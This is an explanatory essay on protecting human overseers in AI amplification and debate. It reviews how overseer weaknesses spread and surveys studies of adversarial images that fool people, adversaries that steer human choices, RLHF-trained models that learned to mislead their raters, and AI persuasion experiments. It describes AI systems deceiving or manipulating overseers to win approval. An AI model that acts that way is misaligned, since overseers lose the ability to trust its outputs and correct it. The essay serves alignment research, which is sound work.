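# Security amplification: protecting the human overseer from adversarial inputs in AI amplification and debate

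## How amplification and debate come to depend on a human

Iterated amplification and debate are two methods for training AI systems on questions whose answers no person could find or check alone. In amplification, a person breaks a hard question into parts and hands them to copies of an AI assistant. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Both methods need an overseer, a human or a human with AI assistants, whose judgments train or evaluate the system. Some text makes people judge badly. An AI system may find such text by chance during training, or training may push the system towards producing it. Security amplification is the problem of combining copies of a vulnerable overseer into a system that is harder to attack.

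The two proposals date from 2018. Researchers now study them under the name "scalable oversight", which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as the question of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. Some experiments use debate to produce training rewards. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weaker judge grades a stronger model's answer with access to a critic's argument about it. Preventing debaters from exploiting the judge remains an open problem, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

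### Where ordinary feedback runs out

A machine-learning system needs a training signal, some measure of how well it is doing. A program can compute this signal for a game of Go, but for many other tasks a person supplies it, by demonstrating the task or rating the system's attempts. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither method works because no single person can do the task or take in enough of it to rate the result. Its examples include economic policy, the security of a large computer network and the design of a transit system. Judging a transit design by building it and observing the results would take ten years per data point.

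Instead of measuring real benefit itself, people measure a proxy such as user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and often goes along with real benefit. Christiano and colleagues warned that if training maximises user satisfaction hard enough, the system may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. A rater who cannot tell a sound cost estimate from one that only looks sound gives both the same mark, so the ratings don't favour the sound one. If estimates that only look sound are easier to produce, training will tend to produce those.

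### One question through amplification

Suppose a city wants to know which of two public transit designs is better. (The example comes from the amplification paper, but some details here are invented.) The overseer, H, cannot settle this in one sitting, but H can ask smaller questions, such as which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what might go wrong with each. The cost question splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Construction splits again into what comparable projects cost and how this design differs from them. Eventually the splitting produces questions that a person can answer from a single document, such as whether the quoted price of an earlier tram line included the trams. The questions at the bottom of the tree, which the human answers directly, are called leaf questions.

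At the start of training, the AI model X gives random answers, so H with several copies of X is no better than H alone. H can still answer the question about the trams, and X learns to predict H's answer. This step, training a faster model to reproduce what a slower system does, is called distillation. In the second round, H takes on a larger question, such as what comparable tram lines cost to build. H puts the leaf questions to copies of X and uses their answers to decide on a figure. X then learns to produce that figure in one step, without the tree. By the next round, H can ask X for the cost of comparable lines and work on the construction estimate as a whole. In each round, H and the copies together are a little more capable than X alone, and X is trained to match their answers.

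Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, an outline of Christiano's scheme, compares this to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program whose network learned to predict the moves a slow search through possible games would pick. The rules of Go decide who won, but here the only standard is how H splits questions and weighs the answers, which includes value judgments such as how much disruption a cheaper line is worth.

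The number of human judgments behind an answer grows quickly with each round. If H may consult k copies of X, the model after n rounds stands in for 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ people. With three copies, that is 13 people after three rounds. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the theoretical limit of the process as a massive tree of humans consulting one another. Reaching that limit would take unlimited data and a perfect predictor, so a real model only approximates the tree.

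A real H does not have time for all this either, so Christiano and colleagues trained a second model, H′, on transcripts of H's decisions, which included the question, each subquestion and its answer, and the final answer. H′ learned to predict which subquestion H would ask next and what H would conclude, then replaced H in producing most of the training data. X therefore learns mostly from a model that imitates H, rather than from H directly.

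They tested this on five algorithmic tasks, including finding the shortest path between two points in a network. X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to H per task, where ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. The results suggest that the training loop is stable, but H was a hand-written program that supplied the decompositions. The paper acknowledges that it did not test the loop with a fallible person in that role.

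The argument that the process stays safe over many rounds is inductive. If each copy of X serves H well, H and the copies together should do so too, and so should a model that imitates them. Cotra lists the two steps in this argument, amplification and distillation, as assumptions that must hold. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) tries to make them less demanding. He calls an AI system corrigible if it keeps the person it serves informed, doesn't deceive them, and helps them correct its mistakes and stay in control. Such a system need not share the overseer's values exactly. He argues that even if it understands only roughly what the overseer wants, it can tell that the overseer would like it to understand better, so small errors shrink over the rounds instead of growing.

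Christiano grants that corrigibility learned through training can fail on some inputs, and so cannot by itself protect against such failures. This matters for security because an assistant that stops cooperating on some input cannot then correct its own failure.

### The same question through a debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, approached the difficulty through checking answers. Someone who could never draw up a good transit plan may still recognise one. If not, a second AI system could point out the plan's flaws. But a claimed flaw may be mistaken or dishonest, so someone has to point out what is wrong with the claim, and so on. They turned this regress into a game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer. The agents then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks the agent who gave the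 most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss.

In a debate over the city's question, Alice and Bob, the paper's names for the two agents, disagree about which design is better. Alice argues for the first, and Bob argues for the second because it costs a third less. Alice replies that Bob's estimate copies the price of an earlier tram line, and that this price left out the trams. Bob says the trams are on the equipment page of the contract, but Alice says that page lists only signals. The judge can then check the page. Whichever agent is right about it wins the debate, and the judge accepts that agent's answer about the transit system.

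The debate reaches the same leaf question as the amplification tree by a different route. The tree also collected answers about usefulness, maintenance and risk, which the debate never mentions. The justification for leaving them out is that each agent has already chosen its best line of argument. If Bob had a stronger point than cost, he would have made it, and under the paper's rules an agent who switches arguments midway concedes. Irving and colleagues base the whole method on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they treat as a hypothesis to test.

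"AI safety via debate" also uses a mathematical analogy to show how much a debate could achieve with an ideal judge. It replaces the human with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that its running time stays manageable as questions get longer. Working alone, the algorithm can answer questions in the class P. If one agent supplies an answer for it to check, it can answer questions in NP. Each further round of argument and reply extends this range by a step, and a debate whose length may grow polynomially with the question reaches PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

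One example is a debate over how many primes there are below 2ⁿ. Alice states a total for the whole range and a count for each half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob picks a half whose count is wrong. Alice then splits that half and gives counts for its two parts, and the process repeats. After n splits, a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Alice always wins if she counts honestly and always loses if her total is false.

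Amplification fits the same complexity class when the class is defined by recursion to polynomial depth, and Irving and his co-authors say they found debate while trying to understand amplification better. In amplification, an independent copy of X answers each subquestion, whereas in debate the answers come from agents with a side to defend, which is why the judge's quality matters so much. Human time is limited in debate too, so Irving and his co-authors suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and using it to judge most debates.

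### How one person's flaw spreads

The prime-counting game works because the judge never errs. Suppose instead that the judge is right about every number below 2ⁿ except one composite number, c, which it classes as prime. Alice can now claim one prime too many and, at every split, put the extra prime in the half that contains c. Her other figures are true, so Bob has nothing else to challenge. The game ends at c, the judge calls it prime, and Alice wins with a false total. If she had given the true total, Bob could have steered the game to c and beaten her. For n = 30, one mistake in about a billion cases is enough for the honest strategy to lose.

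An amplification tree that counted the same primes with the same judge at its leaves would also give a total one too high, because it adds up every leaf, including the mistaken one at c. The mistake affects the total even if nobody looks for it. In a debate, a mistake does harm only if the players reach it, but a player who would gain from it has a strong incentive to steer the debate there.

In the city example, suppose H trusts any figure that appears in an official-looking table. H′ learns the habit from the transcripts and X learns it from H′, so it is present wherever a table appears in the tree. The 13 people behind an answer are all imitations of one person, so asking a second copy to check the first will not expose a weakness they share. Inheriting the weakness is bad, but pure imitation gives X no incentive to produce more official-looking tables than H would.

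Rewarding X whenever H approves reinforces every variation that raises approval, whether it improves the estimate or only tidies the table. A commenter on Cotra's outline similarly thinks amplification is safe when the new model imitates the amplified system and unsafe when it optimises a reward from it. Unfortunately, imitation may not always be an option. Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to learn a reward function from the amplified system and train X to maximise it. From the outset, debate trains its agents to win.

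The small experiment in the debate paper shows some of this. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Given six random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Then an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit and took turns revealing pixels, and the honest player won on 88.9% of images. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the classifier chose among ten digits when alone but only two in the debate. When the judge could name any digit and every wrong guess counted for the liar, the honest player won on 74.4% of images, which is still better than the classifier did alone.

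The remaining errors, however, followed a different pattern. The judge's mistakes were scattered when it saw random pixels, but in debates the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, with a 5 easily passing for an 8 and a 4 for a 9. The experimenters tried all nine false digits for each image and credited the liar if any of them worked, so the search favored the lies the judge was worst at catching. They suspect the clustering came from a rule that let players show only pixels of the pen stroke, which kept the honest player from pointing to a gap where an 8 would have ink. That explanation seems right to me, but a liar can exploit a weakness in the rules as well as one in the judge.

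Irving and colleagues considered that a human judge might have weaknesses of this kind. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and a strong enough system might talk a person into something dangerous through text alone. To counter the second danger, they propose keeping statements short, on the assumption that no single sentence can do the damage, so that Bob has time to point out what Alice is doing. This helps only if the judge can still take in Bob's warning, and if training has kept Bob able and inclined to give one. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *AI safety via debate* (2018), says more directly that debate supplies a training signal for complex goals but does not try to deal with adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a system fail, and that humans might turn out to be poor judges. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell,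 2019) concluded that only experiments on people could settle such questions.

The tree structure itself may offer some protection. Each person sees only a small piece of the problem, which leaves less room for a manipulative argument, and other copies can examine a suspicious document before anyone acts on it. But the copies share the same weaknesses, and the copy above a deceived one reads what it writes. It is therefore an open question whether a system built entirely from copies of a vulnerable human could be harder to attack than that human.

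## What counts as an attack on human judgment

H, the overseer in the transit example, can get the tram question wrong for several reasons, and asking more copies of H helps only when the cause is a rare, random failure. *Universality and security amplification* uses this distinction to define an attack. Christiano imagines many copies of himself working together, all honest and cooperative, except that about one day in a million a copy feels a destructive urge. The group can cope with this because two copies are unlikely to feel the urge on the same day. But a clever argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the group would persuade the others too, so adding copies wouldn't help. He defines an attack as a sequence of messages that consistently makes an agent stop cooperating.

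Consistency matters because majority voting reduces an error rate that starts below one half but increases one that starts above it. Suppose eleven copies of H read a document independently and the majority's reading is accepted. If each copy has a 10% chance of misreading the document, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, the majority is wrong about 75% of the time.

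Christiano's definition covers an overseer who stops cooperating. A debate judge who is persuaded by a false argument still means well but gives the wrong verdict, and a second judge of the same kind would make the same mistake. A more useful definition of an attack is any input that consistently makes an overseer behave badly, regardless of who or what produced it.

An example of random error is H misreading a 3 as an 8 at the end of a long day. Ignorance is H not knowing that tram contracts often price the vehicles separately. Every copy of H has the same gap, so the error is systematic and asking repeatedly does not remove it, but one line of explanation does. An ordinary bias might be a fondness for trams over buses, which tilts every comparison the same way, so someone could measure it and correct for it. An attack is a contract summary worded to leave H sure that the price includes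 the vehicles, even though H knows to look for them and has no fondness for trams.

H's habit of trusting official-looking tables is a bias, and a false table that exploits this habit is an attack, even if a careless clerk drew it up. The habit may do very little harm on ordinary documents, but it becomes harmful when something starts selecting for false tables.

### Where attacks come from

A tram manufacturer bidding for the contract could plant the misleading summary in the files that H reads. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, expects much more of this in a world where many AI systems serve different owners. Each owner would have a strong incentive to use their system to shift other people's values in a profitable direction.

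The model in training can also produce attacks when H's approval is its reward, even if nobody intends them. FAR AI, a research nonprofit, points out in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that the "adversary" may simply be gradient descent, the routine that adjusts a model's parameters in small steps. It cites a system that learned to fool the people giving feedback by appearing to grasp an object without grasping it.

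Searching for good answers carries a similar risk. Suppose a well-meaning assistant drafts 100,000 transit proposals and shows H the one H would rate highest. If one draft in 10,000 contains something H wildly overrates, there will be about ten such drafts, and they will rank near the top. Dai thinks AI systems trying to work out what people most want could run into the same problem with human values. They might find options people cannot resist, such as games and social media more addictive than today's. Or, asked for help with a moral question, they might produce an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

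In amplification, a copy that falls for a planted argument may pass it upwards in its answer. FAR AI writes that a bad answer in one part of the question tree can "infect" the rest. Christiano describes a slower process that needs no planted argument. Copies pass on the ideas they find useful or convincing, so the group selects for ideas that spread well, and he worries that some of these could steer the group towards goals other than its own.

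### How much each training method rewards exploitation

FAR AI compared several training methods by how able and how motivated a system would be to exploit whatever supervises it. It calls the system being trained the "main system" and the machine-learning model that trains or checks it the "helper". Here, the helper plays the overseer's role.

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
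|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Debate and other scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplification by imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The ratings in the incentive column mostly depend on what each method rewards. When the helper gives the reward, a system can score well by fooling the helper. Debate is meant to stop AI systems from tricking people, but FAR AI gives it the same ratings as plain reward learning because it cannot protect against an output that fools the human and the helper together. An imitator only has to match its demonstrations, and the nearest it comes to cheating is copying their accidental features too closely. However, imitation alone only reaches roughly human ability.

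Amplification by imitation is meant to exceed that limit. A copy that hands out subquestions has little incentive to word them in ways that would make the other copies fail, but its ability to do so is high because a model is well placed to identify its own weaknesses. An auditing tool supplies no reward, but if researchers adjust the training run after each failed audit and try again, the main system gets several chances to evade detection.

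FAR AI calls these ratings subjective and draws its evidence from image classifiers, language models and Go programs, so the order of the incentives is more trustworthy than any single rating. Amplification's low rating also applies only when X learns by imitation. If X is instead trained on a reward from the amplified system, amplification belongs nearer the top of the table. Imitation also doesn't remove the threat from the tram manufacturer, who has an incentive to fool H however X learns.

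### People as learned models

Dai argues that these problems should carry over from machines to people. Besides adversarial examples, his argument draws on distributional shift, the tendency of learned systems to fail in conditions unlike those they were trained in. Issawiki's *Human safety problem* gives the example of a cleaning robot that learned its job in a factory and behaves dangerously in an office. A person faces the same problem in a situation that nothing in their experience has prepared them for.

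Dai reasons that the human mind consists at least partly of modules that resemble learned models, which developed on a narrow range of situations without much foresight in their design. Learned models tend to go wrong outside the range they trained on, so human judgment, including judgment of value, probably does too. Dai had earlier thought of human failings as something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases. The analogy with learned models persuaded him that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, ill-defined region of possible inputs, and badly all around it. If so, almost any strong search would run into a failure, not just an unlucky one.

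Dai asks what someone should do on discovering that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May they shut the game down? Does it help to save it first if they never plan to resume it? What if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game? He doubts that gut feeling can answer these questions. Keeping the game running just in case could also be a mistake, because it could waste resources that might have done more good elsewhere.

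Rohin Shah, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, thought the analogy was weaker than it looks. He argued that people can reason explicitly and know the limits of their knowledge, so they should be able to notice when they face such an input. He expected quick, intuitive value judgments to be badly wrong in unfamiliar environments, but did not think it obvious that explicit reasoning would be too.

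Dai accepted that explicit reasoning might eventually reach the right conclusions, given enough time and friendly people to talk to, though perhaps only for the few who are especially good at it. In the meantime it is often wrong, and it probably has its own adversarial examples, namely persuasive bad arguments. Intuition and reasoning can check each other, since people feel confused when the two disagree. But sometimes both err in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, and sometimes one produces so much confidence that it overrides the other. Dai offered Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as possible cases where people got past this check in others, and he doubted that it would withstand stronger optimisation.

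Shah mostly agreed, but pointed out that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the ones humans evolved in, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to those they trained on. If human reasoning were as brittle as a classifier, people would presumably have noticed in ordinary life by now. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Dai's small region, but it tells us little about what a determined search could find.

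Christiano replied that hardly anyone disputes that some inputs make people behave badly. He asked what else the analogy contributes, given that the details of the problem and the available solutions are so different for people. (For instance, engineers can't retrain H on a million hostile images as they can a classifier, but they can control what H sees.) Dai answered that the analogy should make people trust human judgment much less and expect the problem to be harder. That is a claim about how common the bad inputs are, which has to be settled by experiments on people rather than by analogy.

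### Why attack may be easier than defence

Dai also argues that manipulation has a built-in advantage over defence. A manipulator can check whether the target has adopted the intended belief or started acting in the manipulator's favour, which gives an AI system a clear score to improve on. A defender has to separate manipulation from useful information and honest discussion, and nobody knows how to score that. A person could refuse all outside contact, including with other people, who might be repeating what an AI system told them. But that would end the conversations through which people improve their values. Someone with simple, fixed values loses little by shutting out persuasion, so Dai expects such people, and AI systems with simple goals, to have an advantage over anyone who is still unsure of their values. Christiano agrees at least that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating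 values.

But an attacker needs chances to test attacks as well as a score, and testing on people is slow and expensive. FAR AI suggests that humans may have adversarial examples that are harder to find for this reason. Amplification and debate weaken this protection because both may train a model to predict the human's judgments, and such a model can evaluate any number of trial inputs. Some of the flaws found this way will be specific to the model, but the rest will also be flaws in H's judgment.

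The attackers' advantage need not be permanent either. FAR AI points to cryptography, where attackers broke one cipher after another for decades. The Data Encryption Standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, but its successor, adopted in 2001, still appears secure in practice. The parallel is only partly encouraging, because cryptographers can say exactly what it means to break a cipher, and Dai complains that nobody can yet do the same for manipulation.

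### Manipulation and good arguments

Suppose H has always ranked transit plans mainly by cost, and an assistant argues that H should give more weight to people who cannot drive. H thinks it over and changes the ranking. This change of mind would look the same whether the assistant had taught H something or manipulated H.

One test for an attack is whether the same method would have worked equally well for the opposite conclusion. If the assistant could have talked H into either view just as easily, H's belief in one of them is no evidence for it. Flattery can work for either view, unlike a valid proof. H usually hears only the case the assistant chose to make, so H cannot apply this test alone. Debate partly solves this problem by having an opponent argue the other side. Christiano also suggests asking whether H would still endorse the change of view after understanding how the argument worked.

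These tests make most sense if H can be right or wrong about the matter, as H clearly can about the price of a tram line. One commenter objected to Dai that questions of value are different. A classifier errs when its label doesn't match the picture, but a person's values are themselves the standard, so there is nothing they could fail to match. The commenter saw no reason to call H's ranking of two very strange situations wrong, even if it was odd, since all basic values are arbitrary in the end. And if an argument changes the ranking, it has probably changed H's beliefs about the situations rather than H's values.

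Dai replied that some values seem more arbitrary than others. A person has less reason to follow a value caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain than one with a deep philosophical justification, and he considers random responses to alien situations closer to the first kind. He also suggested that values apply to a person's mental model of the world, and that an attack could work by distorting that model. Ineffective charities, for example, may exploit the part of the mind that estimates how much good a person is doing. A donor who wanted to help and didn't is mistaken by their own standard. This second answer seems better to me because it covers many practical cases without assuming that values can be false.

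The objection is stronger in the remaining cases, where the value itself has changed. One possible standard, which appears in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, is that a person's real values are the ones they would hold in reflective equilibrium, roughly after bringing their principles and particular judgments into agreement. By this standard, a person's present values could be mistaken. But the values a person reaches through reflection may depend on which arguments they meet first, and a manipulator can control that order.

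Another approach is to judge a value by where it came from. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that people have reason to distrust some of their values because of how natural selection shaped them. If a bad origin can discredit a value, it can discredit one that a tram manufacturer implanted. But Dale and Saad note that these arguments imply that human values generally need drastic revision, so a suspicious origin is not enough to distinguish manipulated values from the rest.

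People can take a long time to notice that an input has misled them. Someone may realise over breakfast that they spent the night on a game they didn't want to play, and then play it again that evening. If H sees through a bad argument only the next morning, other copies may already have used the answer, and X may have learned to reproduce it. A different commenter overlooked this delay in replying to Dai. The commenter argued that if people can never identify the inputs that mislead their values, the problem has no solution, and if they can, their complete values were never misled.

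## Experiments on how easily people can be misled

Dai and his critics agreed that some inputs mislead people, but disagreed about how common such inputs are and how well they work. Researchers can test at least how well they work. In a typical experiment, a computer searches for inputs that should push people towards a wrong answer, or towards an answer the researchers have picked, and the researchers then try those inputs on volunteers.

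To compare the results, it helps to distinguish between tilting a judgment and breaking it. An input tilts a judgment if it makes a wrong answer more likely but most people who see it still answer correctly. It breaks a judgment if most people who see it answer incorrectly. The threshold is one half because majority voting helps only when fewer than half of people get the answer wrong. The theoretical concern is a much stronger attack, which would mislead almost anyone on an important question, even after they had taken time to think.

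### Altered pictures

It is easy to alter a photograph so that an image classifier takes a panda for a gibbon, even though no person would notice the change. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested the usual assumption that changes of this kind do not affect people. The experimenters altered photographs of animals and vegetables so that ten classifiers would all mistake, say, a cat for a dog. The alterations were visible on a screen but too slight to change what the picture showed. Each of 38 people saw each picture for about 65 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and pressed one of two buttons to classify it. As a control, the experimenters turned the alteration upside down before adding it, which should degrade the picture about as much without making people more likely to take it for a dog.

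Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 29 did worse on the altered pictures than on clean ones, and 22 did worse on them than on the controls. For spiders and snakes, the figures were 19 and 16 out of 24. So the attack affected most people, but each only slightly. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same comparison with the same number of participants, and gives an average rise in errors over the controls of 4 to 9 percentage points.

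Most of the effect disappeared when people could look for as long as they liked, and they generally named the pictures correctly. Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations. People with time to look may be robust, or they may be just as vulnerable but to different pictures. These classifiers are badly suited to finding such pictures because they process an image in a single pass, unlike the brain. If the second explanation is right, a better search would find more pictures that mislead people even when they have time to look.

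Veerabadran and colleagues tested for an effect without the time limit. Their participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side, altered in different directions, and chose which looked more like a cat, even when the photograph showed something else, such as an omelette. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments. The limit on how far any pixel could change ranged from 2 to 16 steps on a scale of 256. At the lowest limit, people in one experiment chose the version the classifiers scored higher 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that was not used to make the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that participants typically felt their choice was arbitrary.

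This bias is slight, and people seldom misidentified an altered picture when simply asked what it showed. With the stronger alterations from the brief-viewing study and no time limit, people sorting cats from dogs made errors 13.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% on the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues think the alterations may have caused some of that gap just by covering up useful parts of the picture.

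*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reported a much larger effect the same year. The researchers searched for effective image alterations using artificial neural networks (ANNs) trained to resist adversarial examples. Such networks respond to pictures more like the primate visual system than ordinary networks do. Every alteration stayed within a distance of 30 units from the original photograph. Two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 units apart, and random noise of 30 units doesn't change people's answers. The 119 online participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal.

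Alterations guided by an ordinary classifier hardly changed people's answers, but when a robust classifier guided them, about 90% of answers no longer named the animal in the original photograph. When the experimenters aimed for a particular animal, 60% of answers named it, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

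The numbers qualify as a break, but "wrong" here only means different from the label of the original photograph. If someone alters a picture of a dog until most people see a frog, then arguably it is now a picture of a frog and the people who say so are right. Elsayed and colleagues kept their alterations small to avoid this problem, and warned that anyone trying to fool people with unlimited time would need a better standard of truth than what people see. The tram question has such a standard, because a contract either includes the trams or doesn't.

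The contrast between the two kinds of classifier may matter more than the 90% figure. People seemed almost immune to alterations made with one kind but were highly sensitive to alterations of the same size made with the other. Only the quality of the model guiding the search had changed. This favours the second of the two explanations for why unhurried viewers had resisted the earlier pictures, so an attack that fails on people may have failed only because the attacker had a poor model of them.

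### Choices in simple games

An overseer's work consists largely of making decisions. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) studied decisions in three simple games, using a method close to what could happen in amplification, where H′ learns to predict H. They first recorded people playing normally and trained a neural network to predict each player's next choice. They then trained a second AI system, the adversary, to steer that network. Training the adversary directly on people would have taken far too many games, but the network could play as many as the training required. The adversary was tested on real people only after its training had finished.

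In the first game, players repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right, and some choices earned a cent. The adversary decided when each square would pay and tried to make players prefer one of them. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so neither square was better overall. The 157 players chose the target square 70% of the time. The network chose it 76.4% of the time, so about three quarters of the bias above an even 50% split carried over from the network to new players. Here too, the attack worked better when the adversary trained against a better model of people. A different adversary, trained against a standard learning algorithm instead of human data, reached only 58.1% when the experimenters tried it on their model of human players.

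The second game asked players to press a key at a common signal and hold back at a rare one, and the adversary controlled only the timing of the rare signals. Its 139 players averaged 11.7 errors in 350 rounds, compared with 9.5 when the signals came at random. In the third game, players entrusted money to a partner for ten rounds and hoped to get some of it back. When an adversary played the partner and aimed to earn as much as possible, it earned significantly more than random play. When the researchers gave it the goal of equal earnings instead, the gap between the two players' earnings shrank.

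These results are averages over players with a few cents at stake, and they don't show whether a warning or some expertise would have helped. CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency where Dezfouli worked, quotes him calling the research "theoretical", although he also thought its implications might be staggering. In the first game, the adversary arranged the rewards so that players mostly saw the target square pay, which gave them a reason to prefer it. They were responding to lopsided evidence, so the game isn't a clear case of bad judgment. An overseer who reads only documents that someone else has selected is in the same position, however well they reason.

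### Raters misled by the models they rate

The evidence closest to amplification and debate comes from studies of people who rate the work of language models. The main one, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), used models that are small by today's standards, so it is partly of historical interest. It examined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method in which a reward model learns to predict people's ratings and a language model is then trained to get high scores from it. The study tested whether models would learn to mislead people because doing so raised their scores, even though nobody had asked them to.

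Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and another to write programs. For the passages, they tried two rewards, one learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments and one from the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that human evaluators mostly rely on simple tests. They then hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The students could run the programs. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

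| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Evaluators who got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward from similar verdicts | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 71% |
| Passages, reward from chatbot users | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% | 90% |

Training raised approval by 6 to 14.3 percentage points but hardly made the models more accurate. Most evaluators got worse at judging the models' work, so a few gullible people don't explain the averages. Lack of effort doesn't explain them either, because the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

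On the passages, the average rate of accepting wrong answers rose from below one half to above it, the point past which a majority vote makes errors more likely. If eleven readers voted on a wrong answer, each with the average chance of accepting it under the first reward, the majority would accept it about 27% of the time before training and about 85% afterwards. This calculation assumes that every wrong answer is equally convincing, which is surely false, since the average probably mixes answers that fooled nearly everyone with others that fooled few. For the programs, acceptance stayed just under one half, so a vote would still have helped a little.

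However, the evaluators' judgment was weak to begin with. With only two answers to choose from, an error rate of 42.9% is little better than guessing. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, too much to read properly in three minutes. The correct answers came from people who had read the passages without a time limit, but those people had not seen the trained model's arguments, so it is unclear how well they would have resisted them. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that more capable evaluators or different time limits might change the result.

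When the model was rewarded for true correctness, it became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem came from flaws in the reward rather than from training itself. The models were trained on a substitute for human judgment, without feedback from these evaluators, yet part of what worked on the substitute also worked on people, as it did in the games. A detector that reads a model's internal activity was almost perfect on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing at identifying the misleading programs.

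*Machine Bullshit*, a later study of RLHF from 2025, also found that training made responses both more satisfying to users and more misleading. The share of responses with the top satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to above 80%. In a benchmark called Marketplace, the same training increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language. These figures don't measure how many people were misled, so they support only half of what Wen and colleagues found.

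A small shift in people's judgement can do damage in this setting, because training that rewards approval favours a misleading phrase even if it raises approval by only a few points, and can then combine that phrase with others.

### Persuasion by AI and by experts

A persuasive argument for the wrong side can mislead a debate judge, and a large study of AI persuasion in conversation suggests how effective a single persuader can be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

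In the first two experiments, the AI systems raised agreement by 13.9 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did. The increase was 4.7 points for ordinary online workers, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had picked the proposals themselves and prepared for about eight hours. After two coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them, they reached 9.7, which is not reliably better than before. The highest estimate for any individual human persuader in the first two experiments was 9.9.

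*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites other studies in which AI models persuaded people better than paid human persuaders and political consultants did. One study it cites found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, but a larger one found only small gains. The size of this effect matters because an attacker targeting one particular overseer would have reason to study that person closely and tailor messages to them.

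An average shift of 13.9 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after a single conversation with an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. AI was more persuasive than humans in nearly all of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Prior knowledge of the issue gave modest protection at best, narrowing the AI systems' lead over humans from 7.0 points to 5.4. Warnings may protect people even less, since the researchers cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

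The most relevant defence for debate was a limit on length and speed. When the AI systems had to write messages as short as a human debater's, and at the same speed, they did no better than the coached debaters. This gives some support to Irving and colleagues' proposal to protect the judge by keeping statements short, but the limit left roughly 70% of the effect in place.

In the fourth experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with an AI system raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

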